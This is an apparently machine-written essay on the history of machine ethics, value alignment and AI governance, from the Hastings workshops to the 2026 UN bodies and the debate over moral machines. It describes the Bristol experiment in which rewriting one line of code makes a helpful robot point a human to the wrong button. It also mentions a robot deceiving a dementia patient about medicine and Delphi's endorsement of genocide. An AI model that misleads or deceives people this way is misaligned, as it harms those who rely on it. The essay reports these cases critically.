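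Machine ethics had no better solution ready. Vallor acknowledged that purely rule-based systems are brittle. A machine that may never lie will tell a murderer where his intended victim is hiding, and a list of exceptions won't cover every case. Like Wallach and Allen, she favoured hybrids of rules and learning, perhaps modelled on the way people acquire virtues by following simple rules and imitating good examples. But she called this prospect "purely hypothetical", and noted that it might require artificial emotions and therefore machines that could suffer. She also reported the value alignment researchers' strongest reply, that a machine able to think for itself about ethics might reach conclusions people find abhorrent, which gives anyone worried about superintelligence a good reason to prefer a machine that defers.

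### What they agreed on

At one workshop, Russell asked whether people wouldn't want to begin work on control and safety even if there were only a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within fifty years. His argument united the participants, who all agreed that the possibility should not be dismissed. Vallor's essay similarly argues that if astronomers saw a 1 percent chance that a massive asteroid would hit the planet this century, nobody would tell them to wait until they were sure.

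People who disagree about the odds can all accept this argument, but it doesn't establish how much to spend, and the draft report left that open. The asteroid comparison also assumes that early work would be useful. Astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path, whereas the participants could not agree on whether studying existing AI would help with superintelligence. A sceptic could therefore accept Russell's 10 percent and still spend the money on current problems, arguing that there was nothing definite to do yet about superintelligence.

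Vallor found more common ground. Both groups wanted AI that is safe and good for people, and they could pursue their research in parallel if there was enough money for both. Preference learning might make rule-based systems less brittle, and ethicists might help make reward functions more sensitive to context. She also wanted the two groups to jointly warn governments and industry against automating safety-critical systems too early.

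David Roscoe, who chaired The Hastings Center's advisory council and called himself the only layperson in the room, wrote that the participants also all agreed that standards led by the AI community would work much better than an immediate attempt at rigid laws. But he had a "nagging concern" that outsiders might have little choice but to trust the people who built AI. The preference for self-governance would make that more likely.

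The draft report ends with three recommendations. Governments, companies and research laboratories should convene an international congress on the governance of AI by November 2019. Universities and funders should support both scholars who work across AI, social science and ethics and as many approaches to value alignment and moral machines as possible. Funders should pay for detailed studies of AI in particular parts of the economy, starting with health care, where companies were deploying systems before anyone had fully considered the effects.

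None of these recommendations is specifically about AGI or superintelligence, although an institute founded to prevent large-scale disasters had paid for the workshops. Research on value alignment might help with superintelligence, but the draft report recommends that funders support it together with machine ethics. Wallach told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that the computer scientists had concentrated on what they could solve with technology, while the philosophers and machine ethicists felt that people would have to manage much of the problem socially. His account suggests that meeting the AI risk researchers confirmed his interest in governance and did not draw him into their technical programme.

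### What came of the contact

The draft report repeatedly calls the workshops "seminal" and credits them with helping to create a worldwide community for AI safety and ethics. This is the organisers' own judgement, and they wrote the report partly to show a funder what its money had achieved. They also acknowledge that their workshops' part in the field's development is impossible to measure, and that historians may or may not remember the workshops.

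Its main evidence is the later prominence of some participants, several of whom credited the workshops with widening their knowledge or their contacts. That is believable, but interest in AI was growing so fast between 2016 and 2018 that many of these people would probably have become prominent anyway. Russell's group, for example, had developed the basic idea of its cooperative game, and had money from the institute and the US military's research agency, before the first workshop. Shortly afterwards, a large grant from Open Philanthropy paid for the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Russell said that the workshops had been very helpful in refining his ideas and relating them to the social sciences, but he did not say that they had changed his method.

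The references in the two essays give some indication of who was reading whom. Vallor cited Russell, Bostrom and a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as well as many machine ethicists. Russell cited philosophers and economists, including Derek Parfit, Robert Nozick and John Harsanyi, but no machine ethicists. He had evidently turned to moral philosophy for help and passed over the people who had already tried to program it. One short essay can't represent a whole field, but the omission is notable because the essay was written for a project meant to introduce the two groups to each other.

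The two groups met at least once more, in December 2017, when the Future of Life Institute held a gathering in Long Beach, California, on the ethics of value alignment. *The Ethics of Value Alignment 2017* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) lists Wallach, both Andersons and Patrick Lin, a philosopher who has edited books on robot ethics, among the participants. It also lists Bostrom, Critch, Shane Legg and Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked out the cooperative game with Russell. The programme covered the questions that the Asilomar principle had left open: who should have the right to decide when values conflict, and through what social or political processes people should settle whose values count (Future of Life Institute, 2017). Lin gave a short talk on "moral gray spaces".

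The Long Beach meeting shows that AI risk researchers still wanted to hear from machine ethicists nearly three years after Puerto Rico, and had begun to treat value alignment as partly a political problem. The same institute organised the meeting and the workshops, so the meeting is not independent evidence of the workshops' influence. An invitation also doesn't show that anyone went on to work together. The clearest later collaboration involving a workshop participant was between two ethicists, Wallach and Vallor, who argued in a paper that analytical methods alone would not produce machines people could trust, and that designers would need to draw on the idea of virtue.

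Wallach nevertheless thought in 2019 that the two fields were converging. He told the Future of Life Institute that they were "very different projects", but that alignment researchers could experiment only on the limited systems they had, so their first experiments were in effect machine ethics experiments. He expected researchers in each field to learn from the other.

The third Hastings workshop partly supports this. Its participants spent much of their time on a personal digital assistant, a program that might book restaurants, screen calls and manage its owner's money. Russell saw it as a good way to demonstrate his cooperative game, because an assistant has to learn what its owner wants and when to ask. For machine ethicists it was a good test of moral sensitivity, because an assistant that served only its owner would pester everyone else on the owner's behalf. Several assistants might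 even learn to coordinate share purchases in ways close to illegal collusion. Both groups could study the same program, and both had to decide how much weight it should give to the interests of people other than its owner.

The two fields' shared problems are easier to show than contact between their researchers, because alignment researchers may run into the difficulties that machine ethicists described without reading their work. Wallach's later account gives this some support. In 2024 he told the Carnegie Council that value alignment had become a "hot buzzword" after the workshops and had "pushed all the philosophers aside, at least for a while". He thought this exclusion was breaking down because alignment researchers who took on practical projects were finding that they needed ethics. He also said a few researchers had started testing how well large language models make basic ethical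 decisions. The results for the models of that time were mixed, and he would not have relied on such a model unless a person with ordinary moral sense reviewed its decisions.

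## What became of the plan for an international body?

Wallach never got the international body he wanted. From 2016 he helped run a pilot project, a congress held online because of the pandemic, and a series of expert workshops. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. These do some of the work he and Gary Marchant had intended for a coordinating committee, but there is little evidence that either came from their proposal.

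### From an American committee to a global one

Marchant and Wallach first designed their committee for the United States. It would find gaps in the oversight of one technology and press others to fill them. In spring 2016 Wallach started a pilot for AI and robotics called Building Global Infrastructure, or BGI4AI, with Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who has also been a director in the UN's disarmament office. Wallach and Marchant said in 2018 that the pilot would begin with a global committee, complemented by several independent national or regional committees, such as one for the Arab countries.

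Wallach and Marchant thought only an international decision could settle whether to restrict autonomous weapons. Countries, and even states within them, were already writing their own rules for self-driving cars. For many other problems, the global committee would publish best practices that each country could adapt to its own culture. Poorer countries stood to gain most. A health ministry with no AI specialists, for example, could look up how others handled software that sets home-care hours. They also hoped the committee would represent people without a stable government, though they didn't say who would speak for them.

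They expected the global committee to end up either inside the UN or as a new non-governmental organisation, under a different name in either case. This makes it hard to judge whether the plan was carried out, because almost any later body that monitors AI and brings people together could count.

The first step was to be a global congress in a fairly neutral country, mainly about AI systems that cannot explain their decisions. Delegates would draw up preliminary guidelines on when such systems are acceptable, what tests they must pass first, and where nobody should use them. They might have decided, for instance, that no public authority should let such a system cut a disabled person's care. Wallach and Marchant assumed that organisations in North America and Europe would already have drafted much of the guidelines' content, so the congress would mainly give other countries a chance to accept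 or change it.

### The congress that never met in Prague

Wallach and James Clark began planning the International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) in 2018. Clark had founded the World Technology Network, which gives awards for innovation. They held planning meetings during the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019. The Hague, Hong Kong and Singapore also offered to host the congress, but the organisers chose Prague. GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) gives the dates as 16–18 April 2020 and the venue as the National Museum. The report on the Hastings Center workshops had called for a congress by November 2019, so the plan was already five months behind that schedule when the pandemic disrupted it.

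The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs convened the congress with Clark's network. ICGAI's list of other supporters includes the City of Prague, the IEEE, the accountancy firm PwC, The Hastings Center, several universities and the Club of Madrid, a group of former presidents and prime ministers. It includes no national government and none of the largest AI companies. That was a weakness because the congress was meant to lead to a permanent institution, and governments and companies would have had to cooperate with it and probably pay for it. In *Catalyzing Cooperation*, the Carnegie Council's transcript of the first online session, Clark described the work as a virtually all-volunteer effort.

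The organisers held expert workshops in Delhi, London and Stanford, and a smaller preparatory one in Brussels in February 2020. Officials from several European Commission departments attended the Brussels workshop. According to GoodAI, the participants wanted to combine the enforcement of hard law with the flexibility of soft law. They preferred outside standards bodies to industry self-regulation, which they thought often fails. Wallach, by contrast, would try corporate self-governance before soft law. The participants also suggested that cities could test new rules as well as new products, so that officials could measure whether a rule worked before applying it elsewhere.

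The organisers postponed the congress six weeks before it was due to open. They moved it to May 2021, according to the World Technology Network, and then replaced it with two online sessions, on 23 March and 13 April 2021.

Most speakers wanted more international cooperation but had different institutions in mind. Carnegie Council's *Meaningful Inclusivity in Governing the AI Revolution* (2021) records Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, calling for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His account of that precedent was discouraging, since the UN founded an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, disbanded it six years later, and had a working agency only in 1957. Eileen Donahoe, who ran the Global Digital Policy Incubator at Stanford, thought that international human rights law already covered the main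 dangers, so nobody needed to invent new principles.

Danit Gal, a former technology adviser at the UN, argued for many initiatives working side by side. She worried that groups of like-minded countries were agreeing on rules first and inviting others later, and would end up with "walled regulatory gardens". Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, added that even open forums favour people who speak the right language and can afford to keep attending.

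### The Global Governance Network for AI

The main proposal from the congress was a Global Governance Network for AI. Between 20 and 25 people from governments, universities, Microsoft and Google developed it at the Stanford workshop. They assumed many institutions would continue to govern AI and looked for a way to make them cooperate. They also wanted to give a voice to people affected by AI who have no say in how others use it.

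ICGAI describes the tasks the organisers had in mind: to act as a trusted broker, monitor developments, flag concerns, and look for remedies in engineering, ethics or oversight. These are nearly the same as the original coordinating committee's tasks. The organisers thought any new international body was unlikely to have enforcement powers, at least at first, and offered only "light coordination".

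At the first session, Wallach mentioned that some reformers wanted to add elections, in which each group of stakeholders would choose its own representatives to international bodies. Elections would partly settle whom a committee would answer to, a question he and Marchant had left open in 2015. But somebody would first have to decide who could vote. For example, no organisation keeps a list of people whose care depends on an algorithm, and many of them may not know that an algorithm is involved.

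The organisers report no vote on the network in their published histories, and no new body followed. ICGAI lists no events after the two sessions. Wallach told the first session that nobody had imagined the congress would have legislative authority. That is fair, but in 2018 he and Marchant had hoped the congress would agree guidelines on opaque AI and endorse steps towards a permanent institution, and the online sessions did neither.

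The pandemic is only part of the explanation. It prevented the organisers from negotiating, and Wallach regretted that participants could only give presentations instead of sitting down to work through their differences. But by 2021 the OECD, the Council of Europe, the UN and the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly rich democracies) all had their own AI programmes. The organisers responded by supporting the UN's plans and trying to help the existing initiatives cooperate. A successful meeting in Prague might have endorsed the network, but somebody would still have had to fund it and persuade those organisations to take part.

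Wallach also turned to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. With Thorsten Jelinek of the Taihe Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Danil Kerimi, he proposed a Coordinating Committee for the Governance of AI. The Global Solutions Initiative, which issues policy proposals for the G20, published it. The proposal recommends starting with an informal forum, much as the congress was meant to prepare the way for a global committee, and cites Wallach and Marchant on the urgent need for coordination. Because Wallach co-wrote the proposal, the citation doesn't show that anyone else had taken up the idea.

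*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) is better evidence that other scholars noticed the idea, because it lists governance coordinating committees among the decentralised alternatives to a single international agency for AI. This shows only that the committee had become a recognised option in the academic debate.

### Did the UN's digital panel use Wallach's ideas?

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The panel's June 2019 report became the basis for his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation a year later, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. Wallach said at the first ICGAI session that ideas from his project had "fed into" the panel's work. He was modest about this, since he was also talking about the many scholars and reformers whose proposals his project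 had built on.

AI is a fairly small part of the panel's report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, which also covers internet access, human rights, cybersecurity and many other subjects. One of its three models for international cooperation contains the closest match to the coordinating committee. This model would expand the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. A new "Policy Incubator" would check whether existing rules could fill a suspected gap in regulation and, if not, form a group to make a proposal to those with the power to act. A "Cooperation Accelerator" would bring together people working on the same issue, and an observatory would follow trends and collect best practices.

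Marchant and Wallach had given their committee nearly all of these jobs in 2015, and both they and the panel left the final decisions to others. The big difference is that Marchant and Wallach wanted a new organisation. Doris Leuthard, a former Swiss president who sat on the panel, told the congress that the panel had not proposed one because new organisations usually take a lot of time and resources.

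The similarity is weak evidence of influence. The Internet Governance Forum had been bringing together the same kinds of people since 2006, and experts asked to improve it could easily have arrived at these additions without reading Marchant and Wallach. The World Economic Forum was also promoting agile governance while the panel was at work.

ICGAI lists Amandeep Singh Gill, who helped to lead the panel's secretariat, and Edson Prestes, a panel member, among the congress's advisers. They may well have known about the coordinating committee. But the list gives Gill a UN post that he took up in 2022, and it doesn't say when either man became an adviser, so it doesn't show that they knew of the proposal while the panel was writing its report.

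The dates in Wallach's account are also a problem. He connected the panel's work with the ideas behind the Global Governance Network, but the organisers held the workshop that produced the network in early 2020, months after the panel had finished, so only his earlier proposals could have reached the panel in time. He also credited the panel with recommending an advisory body on AI with members from governments, companies and civil society, but at the same session Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, then in charge of the UN's technology office, attributed that proposal to Guterres's Roadmap.

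Wallach has a better claim to have taken part in what happened next. ICGAI reports that it contributed to the UN's consultations on the advisory body. This let it put its ideas directly to the UN, although such contributions are easy to ignore.

### The 2023 framework

Wallach was a fellow at the Carnegie Council from 2020 to 2024, according to Global Economic Summit's *Wendell Wallach*. He and Kaspersen founded the AI and Equality Initiative there because they were concerned that AI was deepening inequality and that talk of AI ethics could distract people from that inequality. In June 2023 the initiative and the IEEE Standards Association held two expert workshops, one hosted by UNESCO in Paris and the other by the ITU in Geneva.

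The workshops gave Wallach and Kaspersen good access to the UN. Participants included Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU, and senior officials from UNESCO and the UN human rights office. In July the organisers presented a framework for governing AI to UN officials, and in September they sent it to Gill, who was by then the UN's technology envoy. The submission, Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), says that attending a workshop did not imply endorsing the framework.

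One of the framework's five parts is a neutral technical organisation that would work out which laws, standards and practices had won the widest global acceptance, and keep its findings up to date. This is close to the clearinghouse that Marchant and Wallach described in 2015. But acceptance is a poor test of quality, since companies and governments may accept a standard because it is easy to meet.

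A Global AI Observatory would collect standardised reports on AI systems in use, as near to real time as possible, and publish a yearly report on the state of AI. It would also keep registries of harmful incidents, of new and expected applications, and of where data, code and models came from. A fourth registry would record the history of individual systems, including their tests, their updates and the experience of countries that had used them.

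Suppose a small country is considering buying the software that cut one woman's home-care hours. Its officials could check the third registry and find that a county elsewhere had been unable to explain the system's decisions. That would greatly help a government that can't afford to test the software itself. But the county and the vendor would first have to report their own failure, and they have little reason to do so under the framework.

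The third part is a body with limited powers to enforce global standards. It might issue a "technology passport", so that regulators could more easily assess a product that another country had already examined. The fourth is a set of tools for certifying that systems meet the standards. Companies would not be allowed to certify their own systems.

The last part, "regulation in a box", consists of software or hardware for checking and auditing AI systems. Everyone would get these tools free. Companies would help develop them and could suggest norms, but would have "no final role" in setting or enforcing those norms.

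Wallach and Marchant designed a committee that had no enforcement powers and included industry on its steering committee. By 2023, Wallach was willing to give an international body some power over companies, and he was much more worried that companies would capture it.

The framework was presented as a "skeleton" that left many questions open, including how to keep the institutions neutral and who would settle political disagreements. Marchant and Wallach had left much the same questions to a future negotiation, which nobody had begun after several years of workshops and planning meetings.

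Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London, and five colleagues designed the observatory in detail in a proposal that is part of the same submission. They modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, but wanted it to work much faster. They declared that the age of self-governance was over, and complained that the UN had created many committees with grand titles and generally little effect. They also feared a series of unconnected efforts, none of which would gain enough support to matter, as Marchant and Wallach had about nanotechnology.

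### What could start without a treaty

Wallach, Kaspersen and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, then asked how much of this could begin without a treaty in a paper on soft law, which they summarised in the September 2023 submission. They concluded that only the body with enforcement powers would need a treaty. The observatory would be stronger if backed by a treaty, or at least a UN resolution, but could start without either.

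They identified ten functions for soft law. Several, such as promoting dialogue between countries, harmonising standards, and keeping diplomats and the public informed, repeat the 2023 framework or the original committee design. Others are more ambitious. An international body could write model laws for each country to adapt, which would save small governments work and make it easier for companies to operate across borders. It could also track the computing power that AI systems use, partly to see whether a few companies were monopolising it.

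Wallach and colleagues thought the international body should also pay for things the market won't supply. Their example was a tool for tracing AI-generated disinformation. Such a tool may be essential for governance but unattractive as a product. They also wanted the body to encourage AI models for the public good and the infrastructure people need to use them. They cited an ITU figure that 2.9 billion people had no internet access in 2021, 96 percent of them in developing countries.

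These aims are sensible, but they stretch the meaning of soft law well beyond standards and codes. The paper applies the term to any mechanism that steers AI towards ethical goals, so laying an internet cable could count as a soft law measure. The broad definition also obscures how much more it would cost to build computing infrastructure for poor countries than to write a code of conduct.

Wallach and colleagues were more critical of existing voluntary bodies than Wallach and Marchant had been in 2018, when the pair expected the Partnership on AI to be influential. The later paper describes the Partnership as primarily under the control of leading AI companies, and the Global Partnership on AI as serving the interests of the G7 countries. It concludes that neither had gone much beyond verbal support for international governance. It is more favourable to the IEEE, whose committees consist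 only of experts and use a voting system meant to prevent special interests from taking over. The IEEE had co-hosted the workshops behind the paper, so this praise is not entirely impartial.

The paper also connects the observatory to Wallach's earlier work. It lists the governance coordinating committee, its global version and the congress's network as previous names for something similar, along with a "network of networks" that Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé had proposed. This shows that Wallach saw the observatory as continuing his own plan. Mulgan and his colleagues mentioned "previous proposals" in general and took the IPCC as their model.

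### What the UN created

The UN announced its advisory body on AI in October 2023, more than three years after the Roadmap had proposed one. At least five of the congress's advisers served on it: Gill, Virginia Dignum, Arisa Ema, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng. They were well-known experts, and the UN might have chosen them without the congress. In September 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue, and UN member states agreed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact.

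The General Assembly set up the two bodies in August 2025 with resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Each year they must summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and other interested parties discuss the panel's report and share best practices. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

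The table compares these bodies with Wallach's proposals.

| Function | Coordinating committee, 2015 | Framework, 2023 | UN bodies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Collects existing studies | Observatory's yearly report | Scientific panel's yearly report |
| Bring the parties together | Permanent open forum | Meetings that the observatory convenes | Yearly global dialogue |
| Find gaps in oversight | Continuous monitoring by staff | Technical organisation and observatory | Discussion at the dialogue |
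| Track incidents and systems | Early warning of problems | Four registries | No such task |
| Certify and enforce | Persuasion and outside pressure | Outside certification, limited enforcement | No such power |

The UN has therefore adopted the parts of the plan that require the least from governments and companies. Nobody has to report an incident to the panel or submit a product to the dialogue. Both bodies cover only non-military AI, so neither can deal with autonomous weapons, which Wallach and Marchant cited in 2018 as an issue that could only be settled globally.

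A yearly meeting is also badly suited to the committee's most distinctive job of pressing other organisations until one of them filled a gap. Six months before the dialogue's first meeting, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, were still proposing what its agenda could be. According to CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*, the network made a submission asking the dialogue to move from broad principles to practical measures and to coordinate existing initiatives better. It also wanted developing countries, which until then had mostly been consulted, to share in decisions and financing. Wallach and Marchant had raised similar complaints in 2018.

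Wallach's work may have influenced the UN bodies. He and Kaspersen sent the framework to the envoy's office shortly before the UN announced its advisory body, and they had interviewed the envoy for a Carnegie Council podcast that February. But these contacts show only that UN officials had the chance to use the framework. Evidence that they did use it would be a UN document that cites it, or an official who remembers changing a decision because of it.

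The UN's scientific panel more likely came from France and Canada's 2018 proposal for an international panel on AI, which was modeled on the IPCC. Comparisons to the IPCC were already common when Mulgan and his colleagues made theirs. The UN's panel also resembles the IPCC much more than it resembles a coordinating committee, since its members assess research and leave others to decide who should act.

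## Should moral machines be built at all, and who went on building them?

Philosophers and computer scientists objected to artificial moral agents well before Wallach turned to governance. In 2008 Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued that robots should remain tools in human service. The same year, the ethicists Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller wrote that responsibility for what machines do should stay with people. The fullest critique appeared in 2018, five years after Marchant and Wallach proposed their coordinating committee, so it can't be the reason for the proposal.

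The earlier objections may have influenced Wallach, but he didn't mention them when he looked back on his career in a podcast interview, *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach* (Byford and Wallach, 2024). He described himself as a gadfly who, after mapping out machine ethics, kept looking for the next thing people were neglecting. Still, the argument over moral machines is closely connected to governance, because critics and defenders both ended up relying on it.

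### The robot that changed sides

A machine ethics experiment at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory led directly to a demand for legislation. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) asked whether anyone who can build an ethical robot can also build an unethical one. They imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler. Her robot can see which cup hides the ball, and it stops her whenever she reaches for the wrong one.

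In the laboratory, they used two Nao robots, the same model as the Andersons' care robot. A red one stood in for the woman and a blue one was her assistant. Two spots on the floor served as buttons. Before each trial, the blue robot received information about which button was correct. The red robot then set off towards one of the buttons without that information.

About once a second, the blue robot considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It inferred the red robot's destination from its direction of travel, and assumed that it would go wherever the blue robot pointed. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up. It then gave each robot a score that depended on its final distance *d* from the wrong button:

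score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores more than 0.99. The blue robot then combined the two scores into a single value for each action and chose the action with the highest value. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that did this.

| Version | Value of an action | If the "human" heads for the correct button | If the "human" heads for the wrong button |
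|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does not interfere | Points to the correct button |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the correct button itself | Goes to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

The aggressive robot leaves the human on the wrong button because doing so is worth −0.08 to it, while helping her away is worth about −0.99.

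The result follows largely from the design. Vanderelst and Winfield had put all the robot's values in one line, so changing that line changed them. The "human" was also a robot, and it obeyed every hint, whereas a real person might stop listening after losing once. But their general point doesn't depend on these details. A robot that helps people has to predict what will hurt them, and a dishonest manufacturer can use the same predictions. Somebody could corrupt the Andersons' robot just as easily by training it on the same cases with the verdicts reversed.

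Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard: a robot would check its ethical rules with a secure server and stop working if the check failed. They doubted that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineers alone could not prevent misuse, and that preventing it would require governance backed by legislation. Marchant and Wallach, by contrast, would have tried soft law first.

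Vanderelst and Winfield still wanted people to build ethical robots. They also wanted governance, because they thought ungoverned ethical robots would increase the risk of malpractice.

### Safe machines or moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, examined the reasons machine ethicists had given for building ethical robots and found none good enough. Formosa and Ryan replied point by point in *Making Moral Machines*.

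Wallach and Allen had called artificial moral agents necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answered that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making any moral decisions. Their example was Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack, but leaves the operator to decide what to do.

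They also argued that much of what machine ethicists wanted was simply safety. People already make machines safe by adding features, such as a sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone or a guard over a lawnmower's blades, or by limiting where they use them, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. In their view, calling a machine "moral" invites people to believe that it cares about them.

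Formosa and Ryan agreed that a toaster only has to be safe. But they thought safety was not enough if doing nothing would let someone come to harm, if one person's safety conflicted with another's, or if safety conflicted with a different value. For example, a robot designed only to be safe wouldn't pull someone out of a river. Like the Andersons, they used refused medication as an example of conflicting values. They wanted machines to make such judgements only where leaving them to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

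This is a good answer to the claim that safety is enough, but it doesn't show that the machine itself has to do the moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a self-driving car that can't avoid a crash, so it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group. They classify it as a very simple explicit moral agent. But a programmer chose that rule long before the crash, so in Wallach and Allen's terms the car has only operational morality. The care robot's case requires more judgement, but there is usually time to phone a nurse.

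Machine ethicists had also argued that complex robots would meet situations nobody had foreseen. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead limit the situations a robot can meet. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, makes moves that even its designers can't predict, but this is harmless because it only plays Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, while a humanoid robot at the sink might hit someone. Self-driving cars would similarly be confined to a zone with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

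Formosa and Ryan objected that such zones could make people less safe overall, because human drivers, who are more dangerous, would still be on the roads everywhere else. A car could also break down inside the zone, or an animal could get in. They are probably right about cars. But a care home could quite easily confine a robot to bringing pills and giving reminders. Somebody would then have to govern the robot's use by setting that limit and checking that the home kept to it.

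Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended other forms of governance more directly. They thought it inconsistent to say that robots need morality because they are unpredictable, and then to expect the public to trust those robots. They wrote that trusting the designers requires a code of conduct for them, perhaps in the form of soft law, and that trusting the way companies develop robots requires standards and certification. Wallach and Marchant recommended the same tools that year.

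Formosa and Ryan conceded that moral reasoning could make a robot less trustworthy in some cases. For example, the robot might deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine.

Another disputed benefit of moral machines was that they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagined a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner, but whose car detects the alcohol and won't start. They used the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse. Formosa and Ryan replied that an ordinary car is worse, because it can't consider her reasons. That is true, but a car that considered reasons would have to decide whether to believe them, and any drunk driver could tell it the same story.

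Formosa and Ryan took more seriously the worry that people who leave moral decisions to machines will become worse at making such decisions themselves, which Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. They accepted it as a reason for caution, especially in care work, but not as a reason to stop research, since one robot in a laboratory would not make anyone lose their moral skills.

Other critics had argued that nobody would be fully responsible for what a moral machine did. Formosa and Ryan compared its owner to a dog owner, who can be responsible for the dog's actions without fully controlling them. They also cited a proposal to make everyone who uses a self-driving car pay a tax or buy insurance to cover the harm such cars cause. They admitted that this would not satisfy people who want a particular person punished. They thought regulation or convention could settle who is responsible, so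 their defence of moral machines also depends on governance. Without a law requiring the tax or insurance, for example, a crash victim may have nobody to claim from.

Formosa and Ryan largely set aside the dangers of superintelligence, because simple moral machines don't require anything close to human intelligence. But they suggested that if AGI is coming, it might be prudent to learn how to build moral constraints into AI first.

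Van Wynsberghe and Robbins wanted a moratorium on selling robots "claiming to have" ethical reasoning skills while academics continued to study the issues. Under that wording, a company might avoid the moratorium by selling the same robot without the claim.

Part of the dispute was about the definition of an artificial moral agent. In a joint reply, Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), including Winfield, counted a machine as one even if its designers had built it only to avoid unethical consequences. Many of the "safe robots" that van Wynsberghe and Robbins preferred would already qualify under that definition.

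### The work that continued

Machine ethicists kept building moral machines. The Andersons had started with MedEthEx, a program that gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl, which handled medication reminders. By 2018 they had extended the approach in GenEth, which helps people find ethical principles in a chosen field by examining experts' judgements.

The Andersons said that MedEthEx had found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had explicitly stated before. Formosa and Ryan cited this against van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who had denied that building moral machines would teach anyone much about human morality, though they granted that philosophers might have made the same progress without a machine. Wallach told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that he was happiest with what *Moral Machines* had contributed to the understanding of human decisions, which he and Allen had explained through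 emotions, empathy and social life as well as reason. They could learn this from trying to specify a moral machine, without having a finished one.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield built a working model of the part of a robot that predicts and compares the consequences of its actions. They then used model checking, which systematically examines the states a program can reach, to verify that the model chose actions that would keep people from harm whenever it could.

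People still had to decide the robot's ethical priorities in advance. Dennis and colleagues also acknowledged that their language for expressing those priorities was too simple for many situations in the home, where privacy may conflict with a need to report something. The Andersons' robot faces that conflict when someone refuses a tablet and it must decide whether to e-mail a doctor. Formal checking can't prevent a designer from being dishonest, but it might help an inspector discover that someone had altered a line of code like the one in the Bristol experiment.

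Other researchers also kept building moral machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems that people had built, cites a 2017 paper on home service robots that follow utilitarian ethics and another from that year on ethical considerations in the control of automated vehicles.

Moral machines were still an active subject in 2026. In *Moral Agents with Jen Semler*, Byford and Semler (2026) discussed how to create a moral agent and what the point of having one would be. In December, Scallan (2026) covered a tutorial on formal ethical agents and robots in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*. Selmer Bringsjord's work belongs to the same broad tradition.

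The field remained small, however. Wallach told Byford in 2024 that researchers had done very little work, although a few were planning experiments with hybrids of rules and learning. He said computer scientists liked to think of value alignment as machine ethics.

### Moral judgement in language models

Wallach said in 2022 that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgements until Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI (no relation to Colin Allen). That was unfair to the Andersons, but Delphi did cover a far wider range of situations than their robot. Colin Allen explained in Carnegie Council's *Any progress in building moral machines* that users could describe any situation in their own words, and Delphi would return one of 20 or 30 verdicts, such as "acceptable" or "wrong". He said it was the same general kind of neural network as the language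 model GPT-3, but its makers trained it on narrower data, including people's responses to moral situations.

Human raters found 92 percent of Delphi's answers acceptable, according to slides from the National Academies. If a care robot had the same 8 percent error rate and made ten unrelated moral decisions a day, it would get at least one wrong on more than half of days.

Delphi also gave some terrible answers that the average didn't reflect. It condemned mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children, but accepted genocide if it saved a certain number of people. Allen got it to disapprove of putting a system like itself on the internet. Within a couple of weeks, its makers began adding warnings that it was only a research experiment. Wallach asked some of the better-known machine ethicists and found that Delphi's makers had not consulted them.

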